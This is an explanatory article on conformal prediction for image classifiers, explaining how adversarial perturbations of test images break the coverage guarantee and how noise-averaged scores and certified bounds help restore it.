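# Conformal prediction under adversarial perturbations at test time: how the coverage guarantee breaks and what certified bounds restore

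## What does conformal prediction promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and interest in statistics and machine learning has grown a great deal over the past ten years or so. An ordinary image classifier names one label, while a conformal one returns a set of labels that contains the true label with a probability the user picks beforehand, say 90%. The method works with any classifier, accurate or not, and needs no knowledge of the distribution the images come from. It does assume that a new image comes from the same source as the labelled images used to set it up. An attacker who tampers with the new image breaks that assumption, and since 2022 researchers have been building versions whose guarantee still holds when the tampering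 is of limited size.

### Label probabilities and scores

A classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and computes one number for each label. The softmax then exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives each label y a positive value p(y | x), and the values add up to 1. They are usually called probabilities, but they can be inaccurate. For example, a network that has overfitted its training data may assign 0.99 to a wrong label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat these values as a heuristic to correct using data the network was not trained on.

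The fresh data are labelled examples that played no part in training. In split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the user divides the labelled data into two parts. One part trains the classifier, whose weights then stay fixed. The other is the calibration set, n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) of an image and its true label. The separation matters because a classifier usually fits its own training images better than new ones, so a standard of fit taken from the training images would be too strict for anything else. (Full conformal prediction, the more general form of the method, avoids the split by retraining the model for every candidate label of every test image, which is hardly practical with a deep network.)

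A nonconformity score s(x, y) then measures how badly label y fits image x, with a low value meaning a good fit. As far as the guarantee goes, any function will do. Two are common for classifiers, and Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, refer to them as HPS and APS, after the "homogeneous" and "adaptive" prediction sets they tend to produce. The HPS score is one minus the label's probability:

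s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

Some authors use −p(y | x) instead. This shifts every score and the threshold by the same amount, so the sets come out identical.

The APS score comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. It ranks the labels from most to least probable, adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked above y, and then adds a random share of y's own probability:

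s(x, y) = ρ(x, y) + u · p(y | x).

Here ρ(x, y) is the total probability of the labels ranked above y, and u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Many users set u = 1 to remove the randomness, which makes the score the running total of probability up to and including y.

Take a photograph of a cat for which the classifier's probabilities are cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and fox 0.05. Its scores are as follows.

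| Label | Probability | HPS score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | between 0 and 0.70, depending on u |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | between 0.70 and 0.95 |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.95 | between 0.95 and 1.00 |

The last column shows why the more complicated APS score is useful. The three probabilities, laid end to end, fill the interval from 0 to 1, and each label's APS score is a random point in its own segment. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the true label would be cat 70% of the time, dog 25% and fox 5%, so the true label's score would be uniformly distributed over the whole interval. The same would hold for every other image, easy or hard. Romano and colleagues stress this property because it makes scores comparable from one image to the next. HPS scores lack it because even the true label has a high score when the classifier is uncertain about an image.

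### The threshold

Whichever score the user picks, the rest of the procedure is short. Compute the score of each calibration image with its true label, sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ). Choose the permitted error α, for instance 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the n scores and let the threshold q be the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new image x, the prediction set consists of every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

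Suppose nine calibration images (far too few in practice) have HPS scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.72, and let α = 0.2. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold q is the eighth smallest score, 0.41. The prediction set includes every label with an HPS score of at most 0.41, or equivalently a probability of at least 0.59. For the cat photograph, the scores are 0.30 for cat, 0.75 for dog and 0.95 for fox, so the prediction set is {cat}. This threshold applies only to HPS. To use APS, one would have to compute APS scores for the same nine images and take a threshold from those.

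A finite threshold q requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which means 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only nine examples and α = 0.05, q would have to be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist. The convention in such cases is to set q to infinity, so every prediction set includes every label.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

The proof that this threshold works assumes only that the n calibration pairs and the test pair, each an image and its label, are exchangeable. Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order is permuted, so the same values are equally likely to appear in any order. Here each Z is one of the pairs, and m = n + 1.

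Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. If P(z) is the probability of drawing z, the probability of the whole sequence is P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(zₘ), which is the same in any order. Exchangeable draws need not be independent, so exchangeability is the weaker assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example with two variables that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, yet the variables are not independent, since a 0 in one makes a 1 in the other more likely. Draws without replacement from a fixed collection are also exchangeable but not independent, and an experimenter makes such draws when splitting a benchmark at random into calibration and test images.

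If the pairs are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same fixed function computes each score from its own pair. This requires separate training and calibration data, because if the classifier had trained on the calibration images but not on the test image, the function would treat them differently. Strictly, the calibration and test pairs must be exchangeable given the training data, which holds whenever the training data are independent of them.

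Let S be the score of the test image with its true label. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q, so the probability of coverage is P(S ≤ q). Assume first that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal, and rank them from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, all n + 1 examples are equally likely to hold any given rank. Exactly one of them holds it, so S has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank from 1 to n + 1.

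It remains to translate the threshold into ranks. The test score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, in other words when its rank among all n + 1 is at most k. Hence

P(S ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and with a large calibration set it is almost exactly at the target. If scores can tie, breaking ties at random makes the rank uniform again. A rank of at most k still implies S ≤ q, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound may not.

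In the nine-score example, the test score has ten possible ranks, all equally likely before the data are drawn. The test score is at or below the eighth calibration score in eight of them, so coverage is exactly 8/10 when there are no ties.

The argument depends only on the rank being uniform, not on the accuracy of the classifier, the form of the score or the distribution of the images.

### What the guarantee leaves out

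The probability in the proof is taken over the random draw of the calibration examples and the test example together, so the coverage guarantee is marginal. It holds on average, and coverage can be lower for particular calibration sets or kinds of test example.

The coverage guarantee is an average, which hides variation between calibration sets. Once the nine scores are fixed, the coverage on future images is also fixed, and it may not be 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage over possible calibration sets, a result due to Vovk. For scores without ties, it is a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For nine examples and α = 0.2, the parameters are 8 and 2. The mean is 0.80, but the standard deviation is 0.12, and about one calibration set in five leads to coverage below 70%. With 1,000 calibration examples and a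 90% target, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why they suggest a calibration set of about that size.

Marginal coverage also averages over images. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Overall coverage is still 90%. The same can happen with classes of images. Conditional coverage, meaning coverage of at least 1 − α for each particular image x, would be preferable. But Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, use classical testing theory to derive the known result that a method valid for every distribution of independent data cannot also have conditional coverage unless its sets are too large to be useful.

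The choice of score does affect how unevenly the errors fall. HPS applies one probability cut-off to all images. With q = 0.41, an image whose three probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets an empty set because no label reaches 0.59, and an empty set always misses the true label. HPS keeps the average set small, but it tends to cover easy images too often and hard ones too seldom. Romano and colleagues compared a single cut-off with APS on simulated data with ten labels and a 90% target, measuring coverage on the worst-covered region of the input space. The single cut-off fell well short of 90% there, even with the true label probabilities. APS reached 90% with the true probabilities and came close with estimated ones, though its sets were slightly larger.

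In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), which tested APS on real image classifiers, APS sets of 101 to 1,000 labels contained the true label 97% of the time, against a target of 90%. Overall coverage was on target, so the easy images must have been covered less than 90% of the time on average. APS therefore errs in the opposite direction from the other score on these classifiers, and neither score delivers conditional coverage.

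The guarantee also does not limit set size. A procedure that always returned every label would have perfect coverage but give the user no information. The guarantee holds even if the score is pure random noise. The true label's score then looks like any other label's, so each label enters the set with probability about 1 − α. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, the average set holds about 900 labels. Small sets require a good classifier and a sensible score, and a coverage figure means little without the average set size.

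### Perturbations of the test image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an image at test time to make the model err. The attacker replaces x with x̃ = x + δ, where δ has one entry for each pixel value. The true label stays the same because the change is meant to be too slight for a person to notice. The attacker does not change the training or calibration images.

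To prove anything about such attacks one has to limit them, and the usual limit is a perturbation ball of radius r around x, the set of all inputs within distance r of it. Two distances are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

for an image with d pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An ℓ2 ball gives the attacker a total budget to concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many, while an ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel value to move by up to r, all at the same time. Gendler and colleagues work with the ℓ2 ball and ask for coverage whatever attack algorithm chose the point inside it.

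The same radius allows very different perturbations in the two norms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. Changing each by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. In general, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. An ℓ2 ball must therefore have a radius of at least r√d to contain an ℓ∞ ball of radius r. For this image, that is about 55 times as large, so a guarantee for one kind of ball gives only a weak guarantee for the other.

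Finding a harmful point in the ball by random trial would be slow, so most attacks use the gradient. Training a network involves calculating how much its loss (a measure of its error on the true label) would change with a small change in each weight, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who has the model can hold the weights fixed and do the same calculation for the pixels. This gives a slope for every pixel value, and the attacker changes the image in the direction that raises the loss. In an ℓ∞ ball, the simplest attack is a single step that shifts every value up or down by r, according to the sign of its slope; in an ℓ2 ball, it is a single step of length r along the gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the slopes after each one, and move the image back to the nearest point of the ball whenever it leaves it. The usual loss is −log p(y | x) for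 the true label y, which rises whenever p(y | x) falls, so an attack that raises the loss also raises the true label's HPS score.

A search of this kind can find a harmful point but cannot prove that none exists. The slopes describe the loss only close to the current image, so an attack may stall where every small step looks useless, even though a much worse point lies elsewhere in the ball.

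## Why does a small change to the test image break the guarantee?

In the cat photograph example, the nine calibration scores gave a threshold of q = 0.41. Suppose an attacker alters the pixels slightly, so that cat's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50, dog's rises from 0.25 to 0.45 and fox's stays at 0.05. The HPS scores are now 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95. All three exceed 0.41, so the prediction set is empty and misses the true label. Cat is still the most probable label, so an attack can cause a coverage failure without changing the classifier's top answer.

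A single miss is little evidence that the guarantee has failed, since standard conformal prediction with α = 0.2 may miss one image in five anyway. But an attacker can cause misses on purpose, and the coverage proof then no longer bounds how many occur.

### The step of the proof that fails

The proof in the previous section translated the threshold into ranks by arithmetic, which an attack does not affect. The proof used exchangeability only to show that the test score's rank is uniform.

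*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the proof that isolates this step. If we know all n + 1 scores but not which one belongs to the test image, then under exchangeability each is equally likely to be the test score. The coverage guarantee follows from that alone.

The attacker raises the test score but leaves the calibration scores unchanged, so a large score in the combined set is now more likely than a small one to be the test score.

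In the running example, adding the clean cat score, 0.30, to the nine calibration scores gives ten scores: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.30, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.72. Before any attack, each is equally likely to be the test score, with the other nine serving as calibration scores. The attacker then raises the test score by 0.20, whichever of the ten it is.

| Clean test score | Threshold from the other nine | True label in the set, no attack | Attacked test score | True label in the set, attacked |
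|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 or 0.20 | 0.41 | yes | 0.25 to 0.40 | yes |
| 0.26, 0.30 or 0.33 | 0.41 | yes | 0.46 to 0.53 | no |
| 0.41 or 0.72 | 0.33 | no | 0.61 or 0.92 | no |

The attack lowers coverage from eight cases in ten to five in ten by shifting the test score to higher ranks. Without the attack, the test score takes each rank from 1 to 10 in exactly one of the ten cases. With it, the ranks are 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The lowest four ranks never occur, and rank 9, the first rank outside the prediction set, occurs in four cases.

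Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that mild violations of exchangeability can push coverage either below or above the target, and that the direction can't be known in advance without further assumptions. For example, coverage drops if labels become harder to predict over time and rises if they become easier. Under an attack, the direction is predictable because the attacker chooses a change that lowers coverage.

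### How much coverage an attack can remove

The size of the loss depends on how far an attack can push the score. Suppose that no alteration inside the perturbation ball raises the score of any label by more than M:

s(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M.

If the true label's clean score is at most q − M, its attacked score is at most q, and the label stays in the set. If the clean score is above q, the set would have missed the label even without an attack. The only images whose coverage the attacker can take away are therefore those with a clean score above q − M and at most q. Let F(t) be the probability that the true label of a clean image has a score of at most t. For a given threshold q,

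coverage under attack ≥ F(q − M),

lost coverage ≤ F(q) − F(q − M).

The second line is the share of true-label scores in a window of width M just below the threshold. Gendler and colleagues prove a version of this bound that replaces F, which nobody knows exactly, with the calibration scores. In the nine-score example with M = 0.20, the window runs from 0.21 to 0.41 and contains three of the nine scores: 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. Five scores lie below the window. By the rank argument, the guaranteed coverage drops from 8/10 to 5/10, the same as in the table. (The number of scores below the window varies between calibration sets, so strictly the guarantee is the average of this figure over calibration sets, not the figure for one particular set.)

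*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) shows that no argument can prove a smaller loss of coverage from the same information. The paper considers every test distribution that can be reached by moving each score by at most ε and then replacing a share ρ of the scores with arbitrary values. The worst coverage over all these distributions is exactly F(q − ε) − ρ. With ρ = 0 and ε = M, this is the window formula, and the worst case is the one where every score rises by M. A positive ρ allows for some images being corrupted without limit. If that happened to 5% of the test images, while the rest had only small alterations, the guaranteed coverage would fall by another five percentage points.

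For a particular network, the true loss of coverage may still be smaller, because M is the largest possible rise in score on any image. Many images with scores in the window may have a much smaller maximum rise.

The guarantee also depends on how tight the bound M is. HPS scores lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is always valid, but then the guaranteed coverage is zero. A tighter bound would come from the score's Lipschitz constant L, the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. For an attack of radius r, this gives M = L · r. But Gendler and colleagues point out that such a bound is generally unknown for modern deep networks, and much of the later research is about ways to obtain one.

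### Why scores just below the threshold matter

For small M, the share of scores in the window is roughly M times the density of scores at q, meaning the share of scores per unit of score near that point. For a small radius, M is itself roughly r times the slope of the score, that is, the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. Putting the two together,

lost coverage ≈ r × slope of the score × density of scores at q.

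Qian and Xing (2025) obtain the same three factors in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. When the calibration images are clean, the main term in their bound on the deviation from target coverage is twice the product of these factors. The rest is finite-sample error and terms that are negligible for weak attacks.

Two models with the same coverage on clean images can lose very different amounts of coverage under attack if their scores have different densities near the threshold. Suppose both have 90% coverage and an attacker can raise any score by 0.05. If the first model has a density of 0.4 near its threshold, about 2% of its scores lie within 0.05 below the threshold, and coverage stays near 88%. If the second has a density of 6, about 30% of its scores lie in that window, and coverage can fall to 60%. In a test on clean images, you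 could tell the models apart only by examining their scores.

Rescaling the score does not help. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies M and q by ten, so the window contains the same images as before.

Higher accuracy does not reliably protect coverage either. A classifier that is confident and right on nearly every clean image gives most true labels an HPS score close to 0, so the threshold q is low too. A low threshold keeps the prediction sets small but leaves little room for scores to rise. Since HPS scores cannot be negative, the guaranteed coverage is zero whenever M exceeds q. In the nine-score example, an attack that can raise scores by 0.42 reduces the guaranteed coverage to zero. Measured losses on image classifiers are often severe. Gendler and colleagues saw coverage fall from 90% to about 30% in one experiment.

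### Alterations that do no harm

A change to the test image doesn't break exchangeability if the calibration images are changed in the same way. Suppose a scratched lens degrades every photograph a camera takes, including those in the calibration set. The photographs may be harder to classify, so the prediction sets may get larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the general result. If X₁, …, Xₘ are independent draws from one distribution and Z is a random quantity independent of them, then f(X₁, Z), …, f(Xₘ, Z) are exchangeable for any function f. Here Z is the scratch, which can be random and severe as long as the same f and Z apply to every image.

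Kuchibhotla also states a test, due to Dean and Verducci, for whether a transformation of a whole list of examples preserves exchangeability. A transformation passes if every reordering of its outputs can also be produced by reordering the inputs before applying it. Subtracting the average of the whole list from each number passes, because the average does not depend on the order. Subtracting the average of all but the last number fails in general. For two numbers W₁ and W₂, the outputs would be 0 and W₂ − W₁, so if the numbers differ, the nonzero output must be the last one.

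An attack on the test image breaks the guarantee for the same reason. It turns the list (z₁, …, zₙ, zₙ₊₁) into (z₁, …, zₙ, A(zₙ₊₁)), where A is the alteration. If we swap the last two outputs, the altered example moves to position n. Reordering the inputs before the attack can't produce that list, except by coincidence, because A always acts on the last position.

The user cannot repair the guarantee just by adding randomness. Passing all n + 1 images through the same random filter would keep clean examples exchangeable, but the attacker has already changed the test image before it reaches the filter. Altering the calibration images exactly as the attacker alters the test image would restore exchangeability, as Qian and Xing note for attacks of equal strength, but the user would need to know what the attacker does.

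### Reweighting the calibration images

Statisticians have several general methods for data that are not exchangeable, but none of the three main ones uses the fact that the attacked image lies within a distance r of the original.

The method of Tibshirani and colleagues deals with covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between calibration and test but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. A hospital might calibrate on mostly young patients and then see mostly old ones. The remedy is to give more weight to calibration examples of the kind that has become more common. The weight is the likelihood ratio

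w(x) = (probability density of x at test time) / (probability density of x at calibration time).

The method gives calibration score i a share w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)), where x is the test input. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest score for which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary threshold.

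Weighting works well on the problem it was made for. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, each with five input variables, and shifted the test inputs artificially. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights, and 91.0% with estimated weights.

An attack violates almost all of the method's assumptions, and the first problem is that the likelihood ratio may not exist. The theorem requires that any input possible at test time was also possible at calibration time. Suppose clean photographs store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and an attacker who feeds numbers directly to the model adds half a unit to one pixel. No clean photograph has such a value, so the denominator of w is zero, even though the change is invisible. Aolaritei and colleagues make the same point about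 related methods that guard against all test distributions within some f-divergence (a measure of difference built from likelihood ratios) of the original. Moving every image a tiny distance can produce a distribution outside all of these sets.

Treating the weight as infinite in such cases makes the set contain every label, and a large finite weight has the same effect. With 1,000 calibration images whose weights add up to 1,000 and α = 0.1, a test weight above about 111 puts more than 10% of the total weight on infinity, so the threshold becomes infinite. Even in the wing-noise experiment, when the researchers estimated the weights with random forests, about 2% of the estimated probabilities were exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they had to cap the probabilities.

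Even if the ratio existed, it would be hard to find, because the attacker's method is usually unknown and estimating the ratio from data would take a large sample of attacked images. Tibshirani and colleagues describe estimating a ratio of two high-dimensional densities as difficult even for ordinary shifts, and a small colour image has thousands of dimensions.

The relation between image and label changes as well. If nearly all clean images in a region of pixel space show dogs, an attacker who pushes cat photographs into that region makes cats common there, so the same pixels now go with different labels. Reweighting the images cannot correct for this. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) also stresses that standard covariate shift requires the test distribution to be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data. An attacker who has seen the threshold,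 which is computed from that data, can violate this requirement by tailoring the alteration to the threshold.

### Bounding the loss by a distance between distributions

Barber and colleagues need neither a likelihood ratio nor any assumption about how the data changed. They use the total variation distance between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores and Rⁱ the list one gets after swapping the test example with calibration example i. For standard conformal prediction, their theorem gives

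lost coverage ≤ (1/(n + 1)) × Σᵢ d(R, Rⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the calibration examples. If the examples are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing and the bound is zero.

The theorem remains true under attack, but the bound may be too large to be useful. If the distance is measured between images instead of their scores, an invisible change can make it 1, as in the half-unit example, and the guaranteed coverage is then about zero or less. Barber and colleagues recommend comparing scores, because a score is a single number and doesn't reflect most differences between two images.

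Even when applied to scores, the total variation bound can be much weaker than the window formula. Suppose clean true-label scores are uniform between 0 and 1, all examples are independent, and an attack raises every test score by exactly 0.20. The total variation distance between the clean and attacked score distributions is then d = 0.20. For independent examples, Barber and colleagues bound the effect of a swap by 2d − d², which is 0.36 here. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the guaranteed coverage is therefore about 54%. The window below q = 0.90 holds 20% of the scores, so the window formula gives 70%, which is also the true coverage in this case. The total variation bound is weaker because it ignores how far scores move and where the threshold is.

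Barber and colleagues also allow fixed weights on the calibration examples, which shrink the bound when some examples resemble the test example more than others do. This suits data that drifts gradually. On Australian electricity data from the 1990s, with a 90% target, giving more weight to recent observations raised coverage from 85.2% under standard conformal prediction to 89.0%. When the test image is attacked, there is no similar reason to give some calibration images more weight, because they are all equally clean. Setting every weight to zero would bring the bound to zero but make the threshold infinite.

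### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach, for predictions made one after another. The method keeps a working error level αₜ and uses it in place of α to set the threshold in round t. Once the true label is known, it updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it slightly. Whatever the data, attacked or not, the share of misses over T rounds differs from α by at most

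(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

However, the update needs the true label after every prediction. That is reasonable for stock market volatility, on which Gibbs and Candès tested the method, because the true value is known the next day. Someone who uses an image classifier because nobody has labelled the images usually doesn't get the true labels afterwards.

The guarantee also concerns only the long run. With their step size of γ = 0.005 and α₁ = α = 0.1, the bound is 181/T, so it is vacuous for the first 181 rounds and still allows a miss rate of 28% after 1,000. Suppose αₜ is 0.1 when an attacker starts pushing every true label's score above the largest calibration score. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, so the method can miss 23 labels in a row before αₜ becomes negative and the set includes every label. If the attack continues, the method eventually returns all labels about nine times in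 ten and misses the true label the rest of the time. The long-run miss rate then meets the target exactly, but the sets don't help identify the true label.

Later work improves the guarantee but does not remove these limits. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods and no longer requires the size of the shift to be known. But deriving a statement about local coverage from this bound requires an extra smoothness assumption, which an attack need not satisfy.

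*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that strict control of the long-run miss rate makes coverage in individual rounds less accurate, even without an attack. The paper requires the miss rate over T rounds to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of α on every possible data sequence, so a larger β is stricter. It then measures error as the gap between each round's coverage and 1 − α when the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. The smallest total error that a method can guarantee over T rounds grows like √T for β up to 1/2, no faster than for split conformal prediction, and like T^β above that. This is because even perfect prediction sets have random runs of misses. With α = 0.1, the number of misses in 10,000 rounds has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the count closer to 1,000 than chance would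 has to make some sets too large and others too small. The fixed-step-size rule of Gibbs and Candès corresponds to β = 1, where the average error per round does not shrink as T grows.

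## How much coverage do image classifiers lose under attack?

The drop to about 30% comes from the first experiments on this question, which Gendler and colleagues published in 2022. They tested ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, on three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has as many images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks had 110 layers for the CIFAR images and 50 for ImageNet.

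The researchers randomly split held-out images, 10,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 50,000 for ImageNet, into a calibration half and a test half. They set the threshold for 90% coverage on the clean calibration half, attacked every image in the test half, and counted how often the prediction set still contained the true label. They averaged the results over 50 random splits. With 5,000 images in each CIFAR half, clean coverage varies by only about 0.6 percentage points between splits, so chance cannot explain a large drop.

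The attacker had full access to the network and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which perturbs an image in many small gradient steps. The ℓ2 radius was 0.125 for CIFAR images and 0.25 for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. These changes are tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, a perturbation of length 0.125 moves each value by 0.0023, a little over half the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

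Under a PGD attack, coverage with the HPS score fell from 90% to 27.27% on CIFAR-10, 29.24% on CIFAR-100 and 38.02% on ImageNet. Coverage with APS also fell far below the target, because the attack was strong enough to change most top labels. PGD lowers the true label's probability, which always raises its HPS score, but its APS score jumps only when another label overtakes it. For example, if the true label is cat and its probability drops from 0.70 to 0.50 but remains the highest, its APS score changes from a random share of 0.70 to a random share of 0.50, so it goes down. If the attack instead leaves dog at 0.70 and cat at 0.25, cat's APS score lies between 0.70 and 0.95.

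Gendler and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments with two other convolutional networks, VGG and DenseNet, and found only minor differences in coverage. Coverage on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% for a 19-layer VGG network with HPS.

### Averaging the score over noisy copies

The same experiments also tested a second kind of score, which is the average score over many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise added. Gendler and colleagues used 256 copies for CIFAR images and 64 for ImageNet. They set the standard deviation σ of the noise to 0.25 for CIFAR and 0.5 for ImageNet, twice the attack radius in each case. Calibration and test images are scored the same way, so coverage on clean images stays at 90%. The procedure does not correct the threshold for an attack.

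Coverage under attack was nevertheless much higher, at 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet with the averaged HPS score. The averaged APS score tended to do slightly better. On CIFAR-10, averaged APS stayed close to the target in every class, while averaged HPS varied widely between classes and tended to fall below it for birds, cats, deer and dogs.

Gendler and colleagues also used different networks for these scores, trained on images with added noise of the same σ. A network trained only on clean images is unreliable on noisy copies, so its averaged score barely separates the true label from the others, and reaching 90% coverage takes very large sets. With an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5, their full method, which also enlarges the threshold, returned nine of the ten labels on average.

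The rise from 27% to 87% therefore combines two changes, a new score and a new network. The accuracy figures suggest that the network matters a great deal. The ordinary ResNet classified 89.94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 26.7% of attacked ones. A ResNet trained with light noise (σ = 0.0625), and tested on images with the same level of noise added, classified 87.13% of clean images and 68.96% of attacked ones correctly. More noise narrows the gap further but lowers both accuracies, to 47.99% and 44.41% at σ = 1.

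### Coverage as the radius grows

Two papers from 2025 measured coverage at several perturbation radii for ResNets on CIFAR-10. One of them, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), compared standard and noise-averaged scores, using both HPS and APS. Coverage with standard scores dropped to nearly zero at very small radii, while coverage with averaged scores (σ = 0.25) declined slowly. Standard conformal prediction can therefore fall below the 27% coverage that Gendler and colleagues measured.

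In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) added noise with σ = 0.5 once to each calibration and test image and computed a single score from the noisy version, with no averaging. Coverage held up much better than under standard conformal prediction, even though they did not enlarge the prediction sets. Much of the protection therefore comes from fresh noise and a network trained to cope with it, and averaging is not essential. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker facing fixed noise can tailor the perturbation to it and break the coverage, so the noise must stay unpredictable.

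All these networks are convolutional, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to relate them. Qian and Xing tested one on four image collections, with attacks of up to 22/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. But they also attacked the calibration images, at 8/255 or 16/255, which raises the threshold and so hides part of the coverage loss. With the calibration attack held fixed, coverage never rose as the test attack grew, so the transformer was not immune. Zargarbashi and colleagues also used a transformer, with 97.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but they used it to measure the prediction sets that their method enlarges. Neither experiment shows how far the coverage of standard conformal prediction falls on a transformer when only the test images are attacked.

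Qian and Xing left out ℓ2 attacks because, at "comparable budgets", such attacks hardly reduced the accuracy of their ordinarily trained models. But in the 2022 results, an ℓ2 attack cut accuracy from 90% to 27%. The choice of radius may explain the difference. If "comparable" means the same number in both norms, an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 is 0.031, a quarter of the 0.125 used in the 2022 CIFAR experiments. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 14 times the 2022 radius.

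### Lost coverage and lost accuracy

Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier ranks the true label first. The table compares how much accuracy and coverage Gendler and colleagues' ResNets lost under attack, where lost coverage is the drop from the 90% target.

| Images | Network and score | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy lost (points) | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
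| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, HPS | 89.9% | 26.7% | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary, HPS | 71.0% | 12.2% | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| ImageNet | ordinary, HPS | 75.7% | 19.6% | 56.1 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise-trained, averaged HPS | 75.2% | 65.2% | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | noise-trained, averaged HPS | 50.7% | 40.8% | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | noise-trained, averaged HPS | 61.0% | 53.1% | 8.0 | 1.9 |

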